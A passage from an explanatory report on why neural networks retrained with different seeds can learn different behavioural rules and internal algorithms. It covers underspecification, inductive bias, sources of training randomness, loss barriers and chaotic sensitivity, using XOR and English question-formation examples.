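# Why retrained neural networks can learn different rules, and why those rules are hard to explain

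## What does it mean for a network to learn a rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them. Engineers train networks to label images, score loan applications, and translate or write text. They supply examples, a measure of error and a method for reducing it, and they accept whatever rule results if the network scores well enough, rather than writing the rule themselves. The method starts from random numbers, so running it twice produces two different networks. These may do equally well on the examples, and on new examples of the same kind, yet give different answers for inputs of another kind. They may also give the same answer for every input but compute it in different ways. People use the word "rule" both for which answer a network gives to each input and for how it computes that answer, and in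 another sense for the rules of grammar or chess.

### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a constant, adds up the products and one further constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The constants are the network's weights (textbooks call the added constant a bias). The number a unit passes on is its activation. Units between the input and the output are hidden units.

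Here is a network small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2-1.$$

The fixed function, $\max(0,z)$, turns negative totals into zero. The first hidden unit has weights −1 and +1 on the two inputs, and the second has +1 and −1. For the input (−1, +1), the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is +1. For (+1, +1), both activations are 0, and the output is −1. If a positive output means "yes", the answer for the four inputs whose coordinates are −1 or +1 is yes exactly when the signs differ. This is an old exercise called XOR, short for "exclusive or".

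Training needs examples, that is, inputs $x_i$ paired with target outputs $y_i$. It also needs an objective, or loss: one number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes training as the minimisation of such a number, which depends on the examples and on all the weights at once. A common choice is the mean squared error,

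$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_w(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_w$ is the function that the network computes when its weights are $w$.

Gradient descent is the usual way to make $L$ small. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ has one entry per weight, and that entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the weight grew a little. The procedure moves every weight a short distance the other way,

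$$w\;\leftarrow\;w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

then computes the gradient afresh and repeats. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. *A short introduction to Neural Networks* (2024) compares this to a march down a mountain whose height is the loss. The marcher needs to know only the slope underfoot, but for a large network even the slope was once expensive to compute. According to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), this held the field back until a method called backpropagation made the cost of one step proportional to the cost of computing the network's output. In the simple version that *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives, the descent stops when another step makes almost no difference; in practice engineers often just fix the number of steps. One complete execution, from starting weights to finished network, is a training run.

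Engineers draw a network's starting weights at random because two hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates from gradient descent at every step, and so would always compute the same thing. A computer generates these "random" numbers with a fixed procedure, and the random seed is the number that procedure starts from. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained many networks that differed only in the seed, which determined both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In this report, "retraining" a network means starting a new training run with the same examples, layout and objective but a new seed.

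A network could reach a low loss by memorising its training examples. To check for this, engineers hold some examples back. *A short introduction to Neural Networks* gives a typical division of 70 or 80 per cent of the data for training, with the rest split evenly between a validation set and a test set. Engineers use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the test set to measure the final score. The test examples are new to the network, but they are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training examples. The ordinary test contains no out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training examples.

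### Three senses of "rule"

A programmer who wants XOR can write one line that answers yes if the signs differ. The programmer chooses that rule before the program runs, and a colleague can read it and ask what it is for. People also write code for a neural network, including the layout of the units, the loss and the descent, but no line of it states the rule that the trained network follows. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that language models like Claude "aren't programmed directly by humans" and learn their own strategies during training.

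One way to define the rule, which nobody wrote, is as the network's behavioural rule, the mapping it computes from inputs to outputs, including for inputs that never occurred in training. For the small network above, this is "answer yes when the two inputs differ by more than 1". An observer could reach this description by trying inputs and noting the answers, without looking inside the network.

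The internal algorithm is the series of steps the network takes from input to output. The small network computes the difference in each direction, sets the negative one to zero, adds the two, and subtracts 1. Finding these steps requires examining the weights and activations.

A norm is a standard that a community uses to judge a performance right or wrong. "Stop at a red light" is a norm. It still applies when a driver ignores it, and counting what drivers do would not settle what it requires. People usually mean norms when they talk about learning the rules of a language or a game, and they learn many of these from others who teach and correct them. A network can break a norm, but it cannot break its own behavioural rule, because that rule is whatever mapping the network computes.

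### What can differ between two networks

Two networks can have different weights but otherwise be identical. Suppose we swap the small network's hidden units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The incoming weights, read in order, change from −1, +1, +1, −1 to +1, −1, −1, +1, so every number in the list is different. But the output is a sum over the hidden units, and their order doesn't affect the sum, so the output is the same for every possible input. The steps are also the same, except that the units' labels are swapped. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many similar changes. With the function $\max(0,z)$, for instance, doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every output unchanged. Reordering alone gives 3,628,800 arrangements for a layer of ten hidden units. Comparing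 two networks weight by weight therefore reveals very little about whether they have learned the same thing.

The next case needs networks that reach the same answers by different steps, and XOR supplies some. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained a thousand two-unit networks on the four XOR inputs from random starting weights. They sorted the successful ones into six main types and worked out a clean formula for each. The small network above is one of the six, multiplied through by $\sqrt{2}$ so that the numbers come out whole. Call it network A. Another of the six, on the same scale, is network B:

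$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1+2),\qquad \text{output}=2h_1-h_2+1.$$

For the input (+1, −1), network A outputs yes because its second hidden unit has activation 2. Network B outputs yes because both its hidden units are at zero and so don't cancel the constant +1. Yet the two networks give the same yes-or-no answer for every pair of numbers, not just the four training inputs. The answer is yes when the two inputs differ by more than 1 and no when they differ by less. (Their numerical outputs differ only where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 2, and there both are positive.) A and B therefore have the same behavioural rule but different internal algorithms. One could object that both networks measure the gap between the inputs, and at that level of description their algorithms are the same. How finely to divide algorithms is partly a choice, so anyone who claims that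 two networks compute differently has to specify the level of description.

Network C, also among the six types, differs from A and B in its behavioural rule. It uses the sum of the inputs where the others use the difference:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;-x_1-x_2),\qquad \text{output}=1-h_1-h_2.$$

The table gives each network's two activations and output, first for the four training inputs and then for one input outside the training set.

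| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Network A: $h_1, h_2$ → output | Network B: $h_1, h_2$ → output | Network C: $h_1, h_2$ → output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 0 → −1 | 0, 2 → −1 | 0, 2 → −1 |
| (+1, −1) | 0, 2 → +1 | 0, 0 → +1 | 0, 0 → +1 |
| (−1, +1) | 2, 0 → +1 | 2, 4 → +1 | 0, 0 → +1 |
| (+1, +1) | 0, 0 → −1 | 0, 2 → −1 | 2, 0 → −1 |
| (0, 0), not in training | 0, 0 → −1 | 0, 2 → −1 | 0, 0 → +1 |

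All three networks give exactly the same outputs on the four training inputs. At (0, 0), networks A and B answer no and network C answers yes. Whether this counts as a difference in behaviour depends on which inputs matter. If only the four training inputs could ever occur, all three networks would share a behavioural rule, and C would differ from A only in its internal computation. Neither answer at (0, 0) is a mistake, because the XOR task doesn't cover that point and nobody needs a particular answer there.

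The statement that "the rules change between runs" can thus mean several things. The weights differ between practically any two runs with different seeds, but that difference alone has no consequences for anyone. A change in the internal algorithm matters to anyone trying to explain how the network works, since an explanation of A would be wrong about B, but users would never notice it. A change in the behavioural rule does affect users, provided that they supply inputs for which the two rules give different outputs. Norms, such as the rules of English grammar, do not change when an engineer retrains a network.

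All of these are differences between networks. A single trained network keeps the same weights, and therefore the same rule, unless someone trains it further. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* treats the weights as given and the activations as variables, so a new input changes the activations but not the weights. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the cause is usually random choice among likely words, a different preceding conversation, or perhaps that the company has replaced the network with a newly trained one.

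### The running example: turning a statement into a question

XOR is too small to have a right answer outside its training set. English questions do have right answers there, and they are still simple enough for a researcher to say exactly which rules are in play. The task is to turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb (*do*, *does*, *don't*, *doesn't*) to the front. McCoy and colleagues took it up from the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument about how children acquire English. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, use this pair of statements:

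- "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait."
- "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move."

The task has two candidate rules. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears. Applying the hierarchical rule requires knowing which words form a clause inside another clause.

In the statement about the dogs, the first auxiliary, *does*, is also the auxiliary of the main clause. The other auxiliary, *do*, comes later, in the relative clause "that do wait". Both rules therefore give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A learner who saw only statements like this would have no evidence for one rule over the other.

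In the statement about singing, the relative clause "who doesn't sing" stands between the subject and its verb. The first auxiliary is now *doesn't*, inside the relative clause, while the main clause has *does*. The rules part:

- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

English speakers accept the hierarchical question and reject the linear one. This norm comes from the speakers, not from the training examples, because the researchers built those examples so that every question fits both rules. A network that follows the linear rule therefore matches every training question but still forms some English questions incorrectly.

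The in-distribution test contains only ambiguous questions, on which the two rules agree, and a separate out-of-distribution set contains only questions on which they disagree. A network that follows either rule without slips will score 100 per cent on the in-distribution test. On the out-of-distribution set, the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent and the linear rule 0. Researchers can often tell which rule a network has applied from the first word of its output, *doesn't* or *does* in the unicorn example, so McCoy and colleagues left out sentences whose two auxiliaries are the same word. A score between 0 and 100 per cent means that the network applies neither rule throughout, and its behavioural rule is then a third one that grammar books don't name.

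## Why does minimising error leave the rule open?

The loss averages one term per training example, and each term depends only on the target and the network's output for that example. After training on ambiguous English questions, networks that follow the linear and hierarchical rules therefore have the same loss, provided that both give the target questions with equal confidence. The training set contains no statements on which the rules disagree, so the loss does not depend on how the networks would treat them. The ordinary test contains no such statements either.

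D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, grouped many cases of this kind under the name "underspecification". A training pipeline (the whole procedure, from the data and the layout of the network to the final test) is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about the same error on held-out examples from the training source. A pipeline that checks only that error returns an arbitrary one of them. Earlier researchers had studied sets of equally good models under other names, such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues retrained practical systems with new seeds to find out what happens when people use such models. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the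 requirements engineers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

Underspecification differs from misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink could reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph didn't show, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on the ordinary test. Retraining doesn't fix this, since every network that scores well will use the ink. In an underspecified problem, a network with the intended rule would score as well as any other, but a given training run may not produce it.

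Minimising error is most like solving a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. For example, the single equation $w_1+w_2=1$ has infinitely many solutions, all on one line, and solving it can't show which one somebody had in mind. Training a very small network can mean solving exactly this equation.

### A network with two weights

The network has two inputs, two weights and no hidden units:

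$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

In every training example, $x_1=x_2=1$ and the target is 1. The loss is therefore

$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1+w_2-1)^2,$$

and its gradient has two equal entries:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=2(w_1+w_2-1).$$

Gradient descent subtracts the same amount from both weights at every step. Their sum moves towards 1, but their difference, $w_1-w_2$, never changes. The table shows two runs with a learning rate of 0.1.

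| Step | Weights from (0.8, −0.2) | Loss | Weights from (−0.3, 0.7) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, −0.200 | 0.160 | −0.300, 0.700 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.880, −0.120 | 0.058 | −0.180, 0.820 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.928, −0.072 | 0.021 | −0.108, 0.892 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.999, −0.001 | 0.00001 | −0.002, 0.998 | 0.00001 |
| Limit | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The two networks learn the rules "answer $x_1$" and "answer $x_2$". Both have zero loss, so their gradients are also zero and further training would change nothing. On the new input (1, 0), the first answers 1 and the second answers 0.

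These starting points give tidy results, but the same thing happens from any other. A run that starts at $(a,b)$ ends at

$$\left(\frac{1+a-b}{2},\;\frac{1-a+b}{2}\right),$$

so its answer to (1, 0) is $(1+a-b)/2$. If the starting weights come from a random seed, the seed fixes this answer before training begins.

This problem is not specific to neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give a close counterpart from epidemiology, a standard model with two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. But with ten days the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population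 will be infected at the peak, and with two days it predicts less than 5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated data by gradient descent and found that the starting value of $D$ determined the forecast. Two of their forecasts fit the early data identically but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

The choice among weight settings that fit the data matters when they disagree about inputs that somebody will supply. Contrary to a common impression, this can happen without more weights than training examples. The epidemic model has just two unknowns, and early data could include any number of daily counts. Having more weights than examples is one sure way to get many settings that fit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the standard illustration, a linear system $Xw=y$ with more weights than data points, which infinitely many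 weight settings can solve exactly. But extra weights do not guarantee different behaviour, since many weight settings (the reordered hidden units, for example) compute the same function.

### More data, different data, or a penalty

If the two-weight network is trained on a million copies of the original example, the average loss is still $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, so both runs end exactly where they did before. A different example with input $(t,t)$ and target $t$ contributes $t^2(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, which is the old loss multiplied by a constant. Training on thousands of different values of $t$ might therefore be faster or slower, but it would still leave $w_1-w_2$ at its random starting value.

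One example of another kind settles the matter. If the engineer adds the input (1, 0) with target 1, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\left[(w_1+w_2-1)^2+(w_1-1)^2\right],$$

which is zero only at $w_1=1$, $w_2=0$. Both runs now end there. With target 0 instead of 1, both would have ended at (0, 1). There are now two independent equations for two unknowns.

More data therefore helps to determine the rule only if it includes inputs on which the candidate rules disagree. For the question task, another ten thousand statements like the one about the dogs that do wait would not help, but statements like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing would. A large network might need more than one such statement, because it could memorise a single one as an exception. The two-weight network is too small to do this. In practice, larger datasets are often more varied, because they are more likely to include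 rare kinds of input.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad make the same point about photographs in *Predicting is not Understanding*. If the cars in a training set are always in cities and the birds always in natural surroundings, a network can label the images by either the object or the background. To label a bird in a street correctly, it has to use the object's shape, but the training images contain no evidence that the label depends on shape rather than background. They add that building in a general preference for shape wouldn't always work, because colour or texture is a better guide for traffic signs and some medical images. They conclude that task-specific knowledge often has to come from outside the data, and that scaling up data and networks will not supply it.

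Another change leaves the data alone and alters the objective. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, here

$$L=(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number. This loss has a single lowest point, at which both weights equal $1/(2+\lambda)$. For $\lambda=0.01$ that is 0.4975, so every run that continues for long enough ends near (0.5, 0.5), whatever its seed. It takes patience, though. With the learning rate used above, the error on the training example shrinks by about 40 per cent at each step, but the difference between the weights shrinks by only 0.2 per cent. After ten steps the training error is tiny, while the two runs disagree almost as much as at the start. They need about 2,300 steps to lose 99 per cent of their disagreement.

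The retrained networks all end up with the rule "answer roughly the average of the two inputs". On (1, 0) this gives about 0.5, which matches neither "answer $x_1$" nor "answer $x_2$". The penalty has removed the variation between runs but gives no evidence about which answer was wanted. So agreement among retrained networks doesn't by itself show that they have learned the intended rule.

### What fills the gap

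Many rules can fit the data, so something else must determine which one a training run ends with. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias. It includes the layout of the network, the distribution of its starting weights, any penalty in the objective, and the method of descent. In the two-weight network, the layout allows only rules that are weighted sums. Started at (0, 0) without a penalty, gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5), because the difference between the weights starts at zero and stays there. This is the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. D'Amour and colleagues use the same fact for much larger models, where gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest weights that fit when the output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities.

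Wilson distinguishes restrictions, which rule some solutions out entirely, from soft inductive biases, which leave every solution possible but favour some over others. His main example is fitting a curve with a high-order polynomial. A restriction would forbid the higher powers of $x$, whereas a soft bias would allow them but penalise the coefficients of higher powers more heavily, so that the fit uses those powers only if the data require it.

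The two-weight network can illustrate this. Suppose its inputs are $x$ and $x^2$, so that $f=w_1x+w_2x^2$, and the only data point is $x=1$ with target 1. The equation is again $w_1+w_2=1$, and both the straight line $y=x$ and the parabola $y=x^2$ fit. An equal penalty on both weights mixes the two evenly. If the penalty is instead a small multiple of $10w_1^2+100w_2^2$, the weights end near 0.91 and 0.09, which is close to the straight line. Adding the data point $x=2$ with target 4, which is off the line, would still pull the fit to the parabola, because fitting the data counts for more than the small penalty.

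Many researchers think that neural networks have a soft bias of this kind towards simple rules, even when nobody adds a penalty. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the rule. Wilson uses it to explain why a huge network needn't do badly on new examples. Let $\hat R$ be the error rate on $n$ independent training examples, $R$ the expected error rate on new examples from the same source, and $K$ the complexity of the learned rule, given the layout of the network. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

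$$R\;\le\;\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50,000 examples, no training errors and $\delta=0.05$, a rule of 5,000 bits has an error rate of at most 19 per cent, and a rule of 500 bits at most 6 per cent. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. No one can compute the shortest program, so researchers use the size of the compressed network instead, with a small correction. Wilson cites a bound of this type, which limits the error rate of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

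The formula assumes that a network finds a simple rule that fits, but doesn't show that it will. It also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. The linear and hierarchical rules both succeed on those examples, and it isn't obvious which is simpler. The linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", is shorter for a learner that represents a sentence as a string of words, but the hierarchical rule could be just as short for a learner that already represents clauses.

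A simplicity bias doesn't always lead to the rule that people want. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a garment and a house number. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label in the training data, but a network trained in the ordinary way used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It scored about 99 per cent when only the digit predicted the label and about 50 per cent, which is chance, when only one of the other pictures did. To get networks that used the other pictures, Teney and colleagues had to train several at once with a penalty for responding to the same parts of the image. They note that different starting weights are not always enough to do this. So even when several rules fit the training data, a strong enough inductive bias can lead every run to the same one.

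### Gradient descent or architecture?

Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple rules comes from. On the older view, it comes from gradient descent. A large network has many weight settings that fit its training examples but fail on new ones, and gradient descent somehow avoids them. Researchers call this the implicit bias of the training method because no term of the objective expresses it. The other view is that most settings that fit the training examples also do well on new ones. Almost any method of finding a fit would then succeed, and the preference would come from the architecture, meaning the layout of the network and the functions its units apply.

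Both sides explain some of the same observations. As engineers enlarge a network, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which it can first fit all the training examples, and then falls again. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the belief that implicit bias causes this second fall. Wilson argues that it happens because good solutions fill more of the space of possible weights as the number of weights grows, which makes them easier to find. He argues that good performance on new examples doesn't require an implicit bias in the optimiser.

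In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the architectural view by comparing trained networks with randomly drawn weights. SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the common variant that computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples. For each task, they typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks until these made no training errors, and recorded each network's yes-or-no answers on a test set. They then estimated how often randomly drawn weights that fit the training examples would give each set of answers. These estimates closely matched how often the trained networks gave the same answers. The random-draw probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the sets of answers with high probability were simple and had few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias,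 with smaller effects from the descent method and its settings. Their estimates for the random draws relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Drawing random weights until some of them fit, a method known as guess and check, avoids the approximation. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used it in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. They showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. But the networks they found by guess and check had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. The method is feasible only for very small training sets, because a random guesser has one chance in 65,536 of getting 16 yes-or-no answers right, and each further example halves the chance.

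The result depends on the starting weights. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD reached 83.6 per cent on new images and guess and check 82.8 per cent. With a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent, while guess and check stayed about the same. SGD did worse in the first case because large weights produce large, confident outputs. Once these are all correct, the loss is low and the gradient small, so SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and it improved almost all of them.

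The result counts against the claim that gradient descent adds little, but the architecture also seems to contribute, at least for this task. Random weights that happened to fit 16 images gave about 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two digits.

Mathematical results also point both ways. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data, whereas gradient descent is known to do well. But they also proved that for a linear version of the network, guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect. (Peleg and Hein had found the opposite effect of depth in their experiments,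 though they made no claim beyond small training sets.)

The proof about width covers units whose function is antisymmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, obtained a more favourable result for networks that use $\max(0,z)$, which is not antisymmetric. They assume that a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, already explains the data. A larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, can contain the small one in very many ways, because most of the weights of its surplus units can take almost any value. Once there are enough examples, weight settings that contain the small network are therefore more common than the bad ones. For random weights that fit $n$ examples, the error rate is at most of the order of $wdWD/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. A large network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers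 deep has about nine million weights between its layers, but if the small network has width 20 and depth 3, $wdWD$ is only 600,000. Madhow and Wang don't propose searching for random weights that fit as a way to train networks, since nobody could do it at that size.

Nearly all of this work measures success on new examples from the training source. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as having found the same function if their answers agree on the test set. If the test set contained only ambiguous questions, a network that follows the linear rule and one that follows the hierarchical rule would count as the same. A preference for simple rules can explain why both do well on such a test set without determining which one a run will produce. In the two-weight example, this preference gives no reason to expect "answer $x_1$" over "answer $x_2$", because the two rules are mirror images, with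 weights of the same size and descriptions of the same length.

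## What decides which rule a training run ends with?

When the data and the inductive bias allow several rules, small chance differences between runs determine which one the network learns. In the two-weight network, the only such difference was in the starting weights. Full-sized runs have more, including some that seem too small to affect the result.

### The sources of randomness

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main sources of randomness in training. Two are the starting weights and the order of the examples, which determines the small batch used for each step of stochastic gradient descent. Engineers who work with images often crop or mirror each picture at random each time it is used (data augmentation). Some training methods also switch off randomly chosen units at each step. A random seed can fix all of these choices.

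A computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The processors that train networks split each sum into parts, work on them in parallel, and may combine them in a different order each time. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), earlier work found that this can make runs differ significantly even with the same code, settings and seeds. Summers and Dinneen could turn the effect off in the software library they tested, but doing so reduced speed by about 15 per cent.

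To compare the sources, they varied one at a time and held the others fixed, training a 14-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 100 times for each. All the sources had about the same effect. Pairs of networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the test photographs. The figure was 10.6 per cent for the order of the examples, 10.7 for the augmentation and 10.5 for rounding. Varying all the sources at once also gave 10.7 per cent, so the effects don't add together. This suggests that any disturbance is enough to produce the full amount of variation.

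Summers and Dinneen then changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the photographs. In one such pair, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, by 2.33 after two and by 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks had reached about 90 per cent accuracy. The effect was less complete on handwritten digits, an easier task, where the one-weight change produced only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together.

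### How a tiny difference grows

Some models don't amplify small differences. In the two-weight network, starting from (0.002, 0.001) rather than (0.001, 0.002) changes the final answer to the input (1, 0) by only 0.001. But suppose each input passes through a hidden unit of its own:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v_1\max(0,u_1x_1)+v_2\max(0,u_2x_2).$$

The only training example is again $x_1=x_2=1$ with target 1. To keep the algebra short, let both weights on the first path start at a small positive number $s_1$, and both weights on the second path at $s_2$. The output on the training example is then $s_1^2+s_2^2$, and each step of gradient descent multiplies both numbers by the same factor:

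$$s_i\;\leftarrow\;s_i\,\bigl[1+2\eta\,(1-s_1^2-s_2^2)\bigr].$$

The numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ grow until their squares add up to 1, and their ratio never changes. A run that starts at $s_1=0.002$ and $s_2=0.001$ keeps the ratio 2 to 1, so the squares end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the network's answer to (1, 0) is 0.8. If we swap the two starting values, the answer is 0.2. Both networks fit the training example perfectly, but changing each starting value by 0.001 changes the answer to (1, 0) by 0.6.

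This happens because the update to each weight is proportional to the other weight on its path, so a path that starts out stronger also grows faster. In larger networks, the function $\max(0,z)$ can also amplify small differences. A tiny change can raise a unit's total for some example from just below zero to just above it, and the unit's incoming weights then start to receive updates from that example. Every later training step starts from the altered weights.

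Summers and Dinneen's experiments fit this account. When they made the smallest possible change to one weight of a linear model, which has no hidden units, none of its test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back.

### Loss barriers

Two runs that drift apart may still end at what is essentially the same solution. The distance between their weights is a poor guide to this, as the reordered XOR network showed. Researchers often use another test: they mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions and check whether the mixtures still work. If the trained weights are $w$ and $w'$, the loss barrier is

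$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Bigl[L\bigl(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\bigr)-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w')\Bigr],$$

that is, the most by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the corresponding average of the two networks' own losses. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers say that they lie in the same basin.

The earlier examples show that two networks can behave identically with a barrier between them, or differently without one. If we mix XOR network A half and half with its reordered copy, all the incoming weights cancel to zero, and the mixture answers no to everything. The barrier is 2 in mean squared error, although the two networks give the same output for every input. The rules "answer $x_1$" and "answer $x_2$" are different but have no barrier between them, because every mixture of the two also fits the training example.

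Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find out when a run settles on a basin. They trained image networks for some number of steps, copied each one, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and augmentation. When they split the copies at the very start, the mixtures of most networks did no better than random guessing. With later splits, the barrier shrank and then disappeared, after 3 per cent of training for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 20 per cent for a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with full-length training after the split, and got the same result.

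### The butterfly effect

In those experiments new random disturbances kept arriving until the end of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, isolated the effect of a single one. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, made two copies, and slightly changed the weights of one. They then trained both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. The change went either in the direction of one extra training step or in a random direction. They measured how far the copies had diverged in four ways:

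- the distance between the two sets of weights;
- the loss barrier;
- the loss barrier after reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible;
- the dissimilarity of the activations that the same inputs produce near the end of each network.

In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, changing the starting weights by 0.01 per cent of their size led to a large barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, it took a change of about 10 per cent of the size of the starting weights to produce any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a gentler start to training both reduced the sensitivity at the start, but even together they didn't remove it.

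Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, and larger barriers went with larger differences in activations. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks differ in function, not just in the order of their units. They can't rule out that a better method of matching units would reduce the barriers. They didn't test for particular rules, so their results don't show whether one copy relied on, say, shape and the other on background. They also didn't find the steady exponential growth that a simple theory of chaos would predict, so nobody yet has a full account of how the copies separate.

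Networks in the same basin can still answer individual inputs differently, so the early steps of training may settle the basin while later noise still affects individual answers. This could explain why Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with Kwok and colleagues' on how much the early steps matter. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let them differ, and final accuracy varied almost as much as when the networks differed from the start. But they kept the randomness on for the remaining passes and measured variation in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and looked mainly at barriers.

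Language models may also have sensitive moments later in training. In tests reported in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers slightly changed a partly trained model, then trained the changed and unchanged versions for another 1,000 steps. The two versions differed on the most likely next word 27 per cent of the time when the change was made at a sensitive moment, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent at an insensitive one.

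### When basins correspond to rules

In one set of experiments, the basins did match recognisable rules. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text. They fine-tuned each copy, which means they trained it further for a particular task. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a new final layer.

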